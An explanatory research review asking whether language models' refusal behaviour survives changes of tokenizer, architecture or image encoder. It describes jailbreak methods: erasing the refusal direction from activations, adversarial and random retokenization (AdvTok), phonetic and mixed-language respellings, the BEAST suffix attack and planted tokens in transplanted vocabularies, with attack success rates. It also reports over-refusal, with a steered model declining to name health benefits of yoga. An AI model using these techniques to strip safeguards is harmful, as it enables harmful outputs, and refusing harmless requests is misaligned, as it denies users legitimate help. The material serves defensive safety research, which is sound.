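# Do safety properties survive a change of tokenizer, modality encoder or low-level architecture?

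## Which components get changed, and why might safety depend on them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network to predict very large amounts of text, then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, describes this order and then reports the safety work done on the finished model, including tests with harmful and harmless requests, attacks that plant instructions in material the model processes, and monitoring of the model's internal activations.

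Nearly all safety work comes after developers have chosen the model's basic parts: the tokenizer that cuts text into units, the mechanism that moves information within the network, and the encoder that handles pictures or sound. Developers sometimes replace these parts, mostly to cut costs or add abilities. Safety work done on the old model may not hold for the new one, and where each part sits in the model helps explain why.

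### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "How do I pick a lock?" The tokenizer splits this into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A typical split has seven tokens: "How", " do", " I", " pick", " a", " lock" and "?", with each space attached to the word after it. The most popular way to build a vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. As a result, common words usually get their own token and rare words are split into fragments. The network receives seven numbers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary, rather than the letters.

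Each index selects one row of a large table, and that row is the token's embedding, the vector that stands for it inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what happens next in two lines. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on its way into layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

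Attention is the usual token mixer, the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It draws on the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "lock" can come to reflect that the sentence is about picking one. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it, and starts again. The vocabulary therefore affects both the input matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns vectors into token scores.

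A modality encoder, often trained separately, turns an image into a series of vectors. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream, and they take positions in the sequence alongside the embedded words. Writing inside an image therefore reaches the model's layers without passing through the tokenizer.

Software also wraps the lock question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. Post-training uses this template, so the model learns to refuse when it is present. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at the markers that follow the instruction, because the model's response takes shape there. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also measures at these markers, and for Llama 2 it uses the one that closes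 the user's instruction. The markers pass through the tokenizer too. If a new tokenizer splits the template into a different number of tokens, a tool set to read "the second position after the request" will read something else.

### Measuring refusal

Much of the evidence on refusal relies on the refusal direction: the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each sort, separately for every layer and every marker position after the instruction. They then used 32 further prompts of each sort to choose the candidate that best controlled refusal while disturbing the model least. With $\hat{r}$ for that vector scaled to length one, they erased it from every activation by the rule

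$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf T}x,$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest alone. Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, had declined to write a defamatory article about a US president and heroin. With the direction erased, it wrote the article. The procedure reduced refusal in all 13 open chat models they tried, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

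The title's "single direction" turned out to be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Several pairs were close to unrelated. Yet steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction is still useful for controlling refusal, but finding it again in a changed model would not show that every category of refusal survived the change.

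A linear probe is a simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and compares it with a threshold. A probe for harmfulness might flag a request for bomb-making instructions but not the lock question. The weights are specific to one model's activations, as a refusal direction is.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given test. Arditi and colleagues measured it on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, after editing the weights of several models so that they could no longer represent the refusal direction. On Llama-2 7B, the rate was 22.6 percent with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9 percent without it. On Alibaba's Qwen 7B, it was 79.2 percent with the system prompt and 74.8 percent without it. Because the system prompt cut the rate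 by more than two thirds on Llama but barely changed it on Qwen, an attack success rate shouldn't be treated as a property of the weights alone.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests. When the same researchers added the refusal direction to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B and asked it for three physical health benefits of yoga, it declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A changed model can look safer on harmful requests because it refuses more requests of every kind, so over-refusal should be measured alongside refusal of harmful requests.

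### Four kinds of change

The most thorough change is to pretrain a new model with a new tokenizer. The developer keeps the training data, recipes and tests, but none of the old weights. The motive is usually efficiency, since a vocabulary that suits the text produces shorter sequences, which take less compute to process. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, point out that adapting a tokenizer is a one-time expense, whereas a badly fitting one makes every query more expensive. A drawback of a larger vocabulary is that it makes the model's input and output matrices larger.

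A tokenizer transplant gives a trained model a new vocabulary, with newly constructed embeddings, and leaves its layers in place. Developers do this when they can't afford to pretrain again but need the model to handle a language or specialist field better. A smaller change is to extend the existing vocabulary. Alqahtani and colleagues cite a project that expanded Llama 2's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 61,000 to support Arabic. Developers also change tokenizers to make models compatible, for example to train one model to imitate another's output probabilities, which is easiest if both use the same vocabulary. The methods differ mainly in how they construct the new embeddings and how much training follows.

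Developers also change the token mixer, the component that moves information between positions, partway through a model line. The next version keeps the family name and perhaps the tokenizer. They make this change to handle long text more efficiently. Full attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the comparisons. A state-space scan carries a fixed-size summary from one position to the next, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. The residual stream is still there after the change, so one can still compute a refusal direction, but tools that inspect attention patterns can't be used on layers that no longer have attention.

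Finally, a developer can add an encoder to a text-only model or replace an existing encoder with a better one, which takes far less compute than training a model on text and images from the start. Which parts the developer trains matters for safety. If the developer trains only the projector and freezes the language model, the weights that produce refusals stay the same, but they now receive vectors of a kind that safety training never included. Training the language model further changes those weights as well.

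A researcher can in principle transplant a tokenizer, convert a mixer or replace an encoder without changing anything else, so comparing the model before and after gives direct evidence about that component. A newly pretrained model differs from its predecessor in so many ways that comparing the two gives only indirect evidence about any one component.

### Claude Opus 4.7

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, the model was released on April 16, 2026, and takes text and images and returns text. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it "uses an updated tokenizer that improves how the model processes text", and that the same input can produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. *Token counting*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, puts the increase at about 30 percent over earlier models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all use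 the same new tokenizer.

Counts made outside Anthropic vary more widely. The programmer Simon Willison ran Opus 4.7's system prompt through Anthropic's token counting service and got 7,335 tokens, against 5,039 on Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). That ratio of 1.46 is above the top of Anthropic's range. A 30-page PDF full of text took only 1.08 times as many tokens. A large screenshot took three times as many, but this was because Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution, not because of the tokenizer. A small image took almost the same number on both models.

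Anthropic did not explain in the announcement what it had changed. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives two sets of text-splitting rules inferred by probing Claude's tokenizer, the second revised after a new probe. The earlier rules split a programmer's label such as "getUserName" at the capital letters before any merging starts, while the revised rules treat an unbroken run of letters as one word. This is only weak evidence of what Anthropic changed, because the study does not link the revision to Opus 4.7, and removing a forced split would hardly explain a higher token count.

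Anthropic called Opus 4.7's safety profile similar to that of Opus 4.6, but this is almost no evidence about the tokenizer's effect because so much else changed at once. Opus 4.7 also follows instructions more literally than its predecessor and thinks longer at high effort settings, and Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce its hacking abilities. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether it had pretrained a new model or fitted the vocabulary to existing weights.

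Some consequences of changing the tokenizer can be calculated without an experiment. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens, any limit a developer has set in tokens, such as how much of a conversation a safety filter screens at a time, covers nearly a quarter less text, even if nothing else changes.

### Does the tokenizer matter that much?

Many people have assumed that "changing the tokenizer has a minimal impact" on language models, a view that Alqahtani and colleagues wrote their position paper to dispute. The view has some support, since standard tokenizers work well in general-purpose models and earlier comparisons found only small differences in performance between them. Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer without much thought, and Alqahtani and colleagues concede that this is frequently a sensible default.

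The paper argues that the differences are small because more than 90 percent of common words become single tokens whichever tokenizer one uses, so the tokenizers being compared disagree on only a small fraction of the input. They disagree more in languages that build long words out of many parts, in specialist vocabulary and in text that mixes languages, where splitting words badly can degrade performance. The paper also points to undertrained tokens, which are vocabulary entries so rare in the training text that the model barely learned how to handle them. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which triggered erratic behavior in GPT models. Attackers can also exploit tokenization deliberately, through unusual token sequences or look-alike characters from other scripts. The paper therefore treats tokenization as a core design decision that developers should test along with the rest of the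 model, including in adversarial testing.

The paper reports no new experiments and presents its claims as hypotheses for future work. It is mostly about performance, cost and fairness between languages, with very little on refusal, but its point about common words can be applied to safety. A harmful request in plain English consists mostly of common words, which two tokenizers will probably split the same way, and that is a reason to expect ordinary refusals to hold up. However, an attacker can deliberately use the small fraction of text that the tokenizers split differently, and an average over everyday text will barely reflect those cases.

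### Two senses of "survive"

A claim that a safety property survived a change of component may mean that the trained behavior persists in the weights, as when a developer transplants a tokenizer, does no further safety training, and the model still refuses. Or it may mean that the method works again, as when a developer runs the same procedure on the new model and gets an equally good result. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied come from five families, with different tokenizers and separate training, and the same method for finding a refusal direction worked on each. This is good evidence that the method works again, but because the researchers computed a new direction for each model, it doesn't show that a direction taken from one model would do anything in another. There is no reason to expect two separately pretrained networks to use the same coordinates, even when their vectors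 have the same number of dimensions.

Changing a component can therefore affect safety work in one of three ways. Some of the work carries over unchanged. For example, HarmBench's 159 requests are plain text, so a tester can give them to any model that takes text, though the scores may not carry over.

Other safety work can be reused on a new model, but its numbers have to be recomputed from that model. The refusal direction is the standard example. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applied the 2024 method with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. It specified the layers to examine as fractions of the model's depth (0.36, 0.625 and 0.75), so the same rule can be applied to a network with more or fewer layers. Re-estimating the direction takes hundreds of prompts and no training.

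Developers must rebuild the rest through new training or a new search. This includes post-training whenever a developer pretrains from scratch, because the new network has never learned to refuse anything. After a transplant, however, the layers that handled refusal are still in place, so even the old refusal direction might keep working without re-estimation if the new embeddings give those layers inputs close enough to the old ones.

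## Does a model refuse the same request when its text is cut into different tokens?

A researcher can test how much refusal depends on particular tokens by splitting the exact text of a request into different tokens while keeping the model's weights and vocabulary the same. If refusal fails under a change that small, developers have reason to worry about larger ones.

### One text, many token sequences

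A seven-letter word such as "kitchen" can be divided in up to $2^6 = 64$ ways, because each of the six gaps between its letters can either be cut or not. The actual number depends on the vocabulary, because every piece has to be an entry in it. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "revolution" and a toy vocabulary that holds the 26 letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. This vocabulary allows only nine of the 512 possible divisions of the word. But the options multiply from word to word, so ten such words in a row would have about 3.5 billion token sequences.

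A text can be split into tokens in many ways, but the tokenizer returns only one, the canonical tokenization. Byte pair encoding applies its merges to every new text in the order it learned them. Its tokens also don't cross spaces, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the same word between spaces always gets the same tokens. A model therefore sees "kitchen" split the same way throughout pretraining and safety training, and it learns to put nearly all its probability on canonical sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that including the other sequences changed a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words.

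Retokenization gives the model the same text as a token sequence it was never trained on. Because the text doesn't change, the request is still the same, which is less certain with a misspelling or a paraphrase.

### How early layers put words back together

Three chat models kept most of their benchmark performance when Zheng and colleagues cut the prompts into tokens at random. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1 percent. When every word was split into single characters, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent, respectively.

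Language models can reassemble a word that has been cut into different tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry the last piece's vector most resembled. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases, and 93.2 percent of the words were the closest match in at least one layer. Words with typos were recovered less often, in about 40 percent of cases.

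In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how models reassemble split words. They copied the output of single components from a run in which reassembly succeeded into one in which it failed. In Llama 2 7B, most of the reassembly happens in the second layer. Attention first carries a weak signal about the earlier piece to the position of the last piece. The MLP then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding to form something close to the vector for the whole word. The same two steps appeared in all 12 models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models that encode relative distances between tokens (rotary position encoding), and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

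The reassembled words also affect the model's output. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three chat models text one character at a time and erased the recovered words from the residual stream. Accuracy fell substantially when they started erasing in the early layers, and much less when they started later. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in early layers also reduced accuracy. However, their recovery score doesn't explain why some model families lose less accuracy than others. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51 to 55 percent of the words by this measure and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71 percent and lost 31 to 36 points.

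Models can also fail to reassemble a cut word, and this depends heavily on where the cut falls. Given "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continues much as it would after "advanced", with words such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" or "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word. The effect also varies by language. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages and found average relative losses of about 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces, and comparatively small in English.

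Some of this tolerance develops during pretraining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared the vector at the end of a retokenized prompt with the vector for the canonical one in OLMo-2-7B. Over the course of training, the average difference shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final layer. The ability to write a fluent answer comes later, from instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning treat an oddly cut prompt as misspelled text and continue in the same style, with words like "haviin", whereas chat models answer normally.

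### Refusal holds up less well than understanding

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured whether refusal survives retokenization along with meaning. Their main model was OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the weakest of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested. They took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and excluded them from all later training. For each request, they used an existing attack, AdvTok, to find a tokenization likely to elicit a harmful answer. They presented the requests in the model's usual chat template, without a system prompt. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, judged the responses.

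With canonical tokens, the model gave no unsafe answers. The attack succeeded 40.0% of the time when the model always chose its most probable next token, and 45.8% when it sampled. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, the rates were 32.0% and 38.5%, up from 1.0% and 3.0% with canonical tokens. Even without the attack, random retokenizations that added 21 to 40 tokens to a request produced an unsafe answer from OLMo-2 in 22.8% of attempts.

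The exact rates depend on the judge and on details of the setup. Wolf and colleagues checked 56 responses that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe and found that only 39 gave harmful help. At that precision, a success rate of 0.400 would fall to about 0.28. This correction is rough because the checked responses came from an earlier round of tests. That round had two errors in the chat template, including a missing newline, and a success rate of 0.565. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower rates throughout, but it also gave every trained model a lower rate than the untrained one.

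An attacker also needs a way to submit token numbers instead of text. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and so can customers of an API that accepts token numbers. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't, because the service's tokenizer splits the text.

### What happens to the refusal signal

To see why refusal fails, Wolf and colleagues trained two linear probes on OLMo-2's activations at the last position before the answer, using canonically tokenized prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful from harmless requests, and the topic probe sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or malware. They applied both probes, unchanged, to final-layer activations from 63 held-out harmful requests.

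| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the attack | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Adversarial | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Under attack, the topic probe still scored above the 0.35 that always guessing the most common topic would score, so the subject of the request stayed partly readable. The probe did no worse under attack than under random retokenization. The refusal probe did much worse under attack, labeling 68 percent of the harmful requests as harmless. But random retokenization alone accounts for more than half of its drop, so much of the weakness appears without a deliberate search for it.

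The attacked model can still refuse if its refusal signal is strengthened. Wolf and colleagues computed a refusal direction at layer 16 and tested it on 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction back into the activations from the last position of the prompt onward, the model refused 78.7 percent of the requests. The unsafe rate fell to 5.0 percent, compared with 92.5 percent when they added a random direction of the same length. The layers that turn the signal into a refusal therefore still work, but the signal they receive is too weak. In an earlier run, adding the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts.

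Wolf and colleagues conclude that the signal is absent under attack, rather than present in another direction that the old probe misses. Their evidence is thin. They refitted the probe for each model, but always on canonical prompts, so refitting it for the untrained model just repeated the original fit. A probe trained on retokenized prompts might still find the signal. They also ran the probes only on OLMo-2, so we don't know whether refusal fails in the same way in the other two models.

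### Why ordinary training leaves this gap

Two propositions in the same paper specify what training does and doesn't require of a model. Let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be the set of valid tokenizations of a text $x$, $t_c(x)$ the canonical one, and $q(t \mid x)$ the probability that the training pipeline cuts $x$ into the tokens $t$. With an ordinary tokenizer, $q(t_c(x) \mid x) = 1$. The model assigns each token sequence a probability $P_\theta(t)$, and the probability of the text is the sum over all its tokenizations, $P_\theta(x) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(x)} P_\theta(t)$.

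Proposition 1 covers training in which the text to be predicted is cut at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(T)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid X))].$$

The left side is the average training loss on the tokens $T$. The first term on the right is the loss from predicting the text itself. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the cuts are. The last term, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over cuts is from the pipeline's, and it is zero only when they match. Random cuts therefore add at least $H$ to the loss. If a pipeline chose evenly among 64 ways to cut a word, this would add at least $\log 64$, about 4.2 nats, even though the choice doesn't affect the word's meaning. The model with the lowest loss would also write randomly cut text. Wolf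 and colleagues observed this in a model trained with heavy random cutting of both prompts and answers, which produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 0.92.

Proposition 2 covers the case in which the pipeline cuts only the prompt $Z$ at random, into tokens $t^Z$, and leaves the answer $X$ canonical. With $\mu$ for the true distribution of prompts and answers,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(t_c(X) \mid t^Z)] = H_\mu(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid Z) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid t^Z))] + \mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(t_c(X) \mid X, t^Z)].$$

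The last two terms can both reach zero, so the lowest possible loss is $H_\mu(X \mid Z)$, the same as in ordinary training. This is because the cuts in a prompt add no information about the right answer once the text is known. Ordinary training specifies the answer for only one tokenization of each prompt, so refusal on the other $|\mathcal{T}(Z)| - 1$ depends entirely on how the model generalizes. In principle, a developer can train the model to give the same answers on all of them without raising the lowest possible loss. But both propositions describe the best attainable loss, and a few hundred training steps can still damage a real model.

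### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to behave on a retokenized prompt as it already does on the canonical one. One version works as follows:

1. They make a frozen copy of the model, the reference, and train the original, the student.
2. The reference receives a canonical prompt and writes a continuation $y$ of up to 128 tokens. For a harmful request, this will normally be a refusal.
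3. They draw eight random tokenizations of the same prompt, which on average contain 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one.
4. The student receives each tokenization $t_i$ followed by $y$. At every position they compare its next-token probabilities, $\pi_\theta$, with those of the reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t_c, t_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid t_i, y_{<j})}.$$

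5. They update the student on the two tokenizations with the largest differences, and on the canonical prompt so that its normal behavior stays put.

A second version, representation matching, compares the residual streams in every layer at the end of the prompt and needs no continuation. Neither version uses labels or reference answers written by people. The main run drew 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful requests and the rest were everyday instructions.

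The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B. The last column shows over-refusal on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Attack success, most probable token | Attack success, sampled | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.065 |
| Same method, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.426 | 0.102 |
| KL version, harmless prompts only | 0.315 | 0.402 | 0.045 |
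| KL version, harmful and harmless prompts | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Representation matching, harmful and harmless prompts | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.064 |

With the KL version, attack success fell from 0.400 to 0.020 and over-refusal barely changed. The refusal probe fitted before any of this training scored 0.921 under attack, so the signal had returned along its old direction. Training on lightly retokenized prompts, with 1.28 times the usual number of tokens, lowered attack success only to 0.165.

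The training needed harmful prompts to restore refusal. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between retokenized harmful requests and their canonical versions, but attack success fell only to 0.315 and the refusal probe stayed at 0.333. The remaining difference presumably included the part of the representation on which refusal depends.

The side effects vary a lot between models. The KL version lowered OLMo-2's scores by 3 to 5 points on each of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). It lowered the two smaller models' IFEval scores by more than 20 points, and raised Llama's over-refusal from 0.060 to 0.190. Representation matching lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 54 points.

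Protection against other attacks is also uneven. After KL training, the success of BEAST, an attack that appends a string of tokens to the request, rose from 0.655 to 0.816 against OLMo-2 and from 0.465 to 0.735 against Gemma, but fell against Llama. Representation matching lowered BEAST's success on all three models, but part of that drop came from broken output rather than refusals. On Gemma, 41 percent of the responses under this attack were degenerate text, such as one token repeated over and over, which the researchers didn't count as harmful.

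The benefit of KL training carried over to misspellings, which the training had never included. Before this training, eight random character substitutions in a harmful request raised OLMo-2's unsafe rate from 0.000 to 0.195. The rate on misspelled requests was 0.000 after KL training and 0.265 after training on harmless prompts alone.

### Phonetic spellings

Unlike random substitutions, phonetic spellings such as "dezain" for "design" occur in ordinary writing. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied such spellings in messages that mix Hindi and English in Latin script. They rewrote 460 harmful prompts in three forms: English, mixed Hindi and English with normal spelling, and the same mixture with sensitive words respelled by sound. A user needs no special access to do this, because the respelling alone makes an ordinary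 tokenizer cut the words into unusual pieces.

On Llama-3-8B, attack success rose from 0.06 in English to 0.34 in mixed-language text and 0.63 when phonetic spelling was added. On GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.10 to 0.24 and then 0.50. Nearly all the answers from these two models were relevant to the original request, so the altered text still conveyed it. Phonetic spelling lowered attack success from 0.65 to 0.55 on Gemma 7B and from 0.74 to 0.68 on Mistral 7B. Much of the effect comes from mixing the languages, and phonetic spelling adds to it only in some models.

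Aswal and Jaiswal then looked for the layer at which Llama stops distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a probe at each layer to make this distinction on English prompts and applied it to the phonetic ones. Its accuracy on these started at about 0.50 (chance), reached about 0.99 in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to 0.50 in layers 24 to 32. Llama represented harm in much the same way for both kinds of text in its middle layers but not in its later ones.

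The repair froze everything up to layer 17 and trained layers 18 to 32 to give the same outputs and similar activations for a phonetic prompt as for its English version. It resembles consistency training and likewise used no refusal labels. Probe accuracy in the later layers rose above 0.9, and attack success on 521 automatically respelled prompts fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Refusal recovered only partly even though the probes recovered almost completely, so accurate probes do not prove that the model will refuse.

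The paper attributes the whole effect to the tokenizer, but its experiments don't establish this. The phonetic prompts differ from the English ones in language and spelling as well as in tokens, and the layer-by-layer comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Layer 17 is also unlikely to be a general boundary. Wolf and colleagues measured four layers of OLMo-2 and found that randomly retokenized harmful requests were already far from their canonical versions at layer 8 and furthest at layer 16. The two studies agree that a model can interpret a request correctly without representing it as something to refuse, and that training it to match its own normal behavior helps.

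### From new cuts to a new tokenizer

These researchers all gave models familiar tokens in unfamiliar combinations, rather than replacing the tokenizer. How far their results apply to a tokenizer change depends on the kind of change.

The rate of 0.400 is least informative about a model pretrained from scratch with a new vocabulary, and it does not predict how often such a model would comply. The model encounters its new canonical tokenization in pretraining, in safety training and when people type their requests. The new vocabulary also creates a new set of token sequences that safety training never covers, though an attack found on the old model may not be a valid sequence in the new one. Only byte-level models avoid this problem, because they have one encoding per text.

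The evidence applies much more directly when a developer prunes the vocabulary of a finished model. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning or replacing a vocabulary after pretraining changes how the same text reaches the model. If the developer only removes entries, the remaining tokens keep their embeddings and the affected words are retokenized. The effect should usually be milder than in Wolf and colleagues' tests, since a sensible developer would keep common words whole. A tokenizer transplant also introduces new embeddings that the model's layers have never received, which retokenization can't imitate.

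Even so, a developer who transplants a tokenizer and fits the new embeddings on everyday text may bring the model's activations close to their old values and see good benchmark scores, but still end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. Training on harmless prompts brought OLMo-2's activations similarly close, and the attack still worked on almost a third of the harmful requests.

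## What happens to refusal when a finished model is given a new tokenizer?

A tokenizer transplant leaves the layers that handle refusal in place but changes the vectors that reach them. The most detailed transplant studies tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusal. Their results are still useful because models learn both instruction following and refusal in post-training. Instruction following survived almost intact in some experiments, but in others it collapsed while knowledge scores stayed close to normal.

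### Building new embeddings from shared tokens

The tokenizer transplant that takes the least compute needs no training. Suppose a developer wants to give one model, the base, the vocabulary of another, the donor. Many tokens, such as " the" and " lock", appear in both vocabularies, and the base keeps its own embeddings for these. For each token that only the donor has, the developer can use the donor's embeddings to find how the token relates to the shared ones, then reproduce that relationship among the base's embeddings. Copying the donor's embedding directly wouldn't work, because separately trained models don't share coordinates.

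Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, give a formula that covers most methods of this kind. Let the rows of $\Phi_d$ be the donor's vectors for the shared tokens, which serve as anchors, and let the rows of $\Phi_b$ be the base's vectors for the same tokens. For a token that only the donor has, with vector $x_d$, the method finds coefficients $\beta$ that rebuild the vector from the donor's anchors, and then applies the same coefficients to the base's anchors:

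$$x_d \approx \Phi_d^{\mathsf T}\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{x}_b = \Phi_b^{\mathsf T}\beta.$$

A common way to choose the coefficients is orthogonal matching pursuit, which uses only a few anchors for each token. It picks the anchor most closely aligned with $x_d$ and fits a coefficient. It then picks the anchor most closely aligned with the unexplained remainder, refits all the coefficients, and repeats this step until it reaches a set number of anchors.

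A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the donor's anchors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the new token lies at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. If the base's vectors for the same two anchors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the new token ends up at

$$0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.4).$$

The token is still equally similar to both anchors, but its cosine similarity to each has fallen from 0.71 to 0.45, and so has its length. Both fell because the anchors are at right angles in the donor but about 127 degrees apart in the base. If the base's anchors had been a rotated copy of the donor's, every length and angle would have carried over.

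According to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, the method works because the embeddings of different pretrained models are roughly rotated copies of each other on the tokens they share. The project used the method to move three Qwen3 models from a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens to a Portuguese one of 49,000, which removed about 68 percent of the embedding parameters. The models kept much of their performance on a harder set of benchmarks but scored lower than before on an easier set that is more sensitive to language modeling. All three were base models without post-training, so the results can't show what a transplant does to trained refusals.

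The approximation can also be poor for one group of tokens even when it is good for most. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) recommends handling number tokens separately, because models represent them in structurally different ways. Liu and colleagues demonstrate that a transplanted vocabulary can also carry tokens that an attacker planted in the donor.

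### Training the model to imitate itself

Developers who can do some training usually train the model further, starting from these approximate embeddings. The simplest option is ordinary next-token prediction on example conversations, but this teaches the model to write like the examples, which may not match how it behaved before the transplant.

Cross-tokenizer distillation trains a copy of the original model with the new tokenizer (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of the original (the teacher). If both used the same vocabulary, the developer could compare their probabilities for every possible next token. This direct comparison doesn't work with different vocabularies, because the lists of tokens don't match and the tokens end at different places in the text.

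*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) deals with this by comparing stretches of text instead of tokens. The method, ALM for short, works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and gives a copy the new tokenizer. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies keep their embeddings. Each new token starts with the average embedding of the old tokens that spell it.
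2. Both models process the same text, each with its own tokenizer.
3. The method finds the shortest stretches that start and end at a token boundary in both versions. If the old tokenizer cuts "unlocking" into "un" and "locking", and the new one cuts it into "unlock" and "ing", the shortest shared stretch is the whole word.
4. It multiplies the token probabilities within each stretch. If the teacher gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the word has a probability of 0.3. If the student gives its two tokens 0.4 and 0.5, the word has a probability of 0.2.
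5. It updates the student to bring the two numbers closer together.

With $p_T(c)$ and $p_S(c)$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities of a stretch $c$, the training loss is

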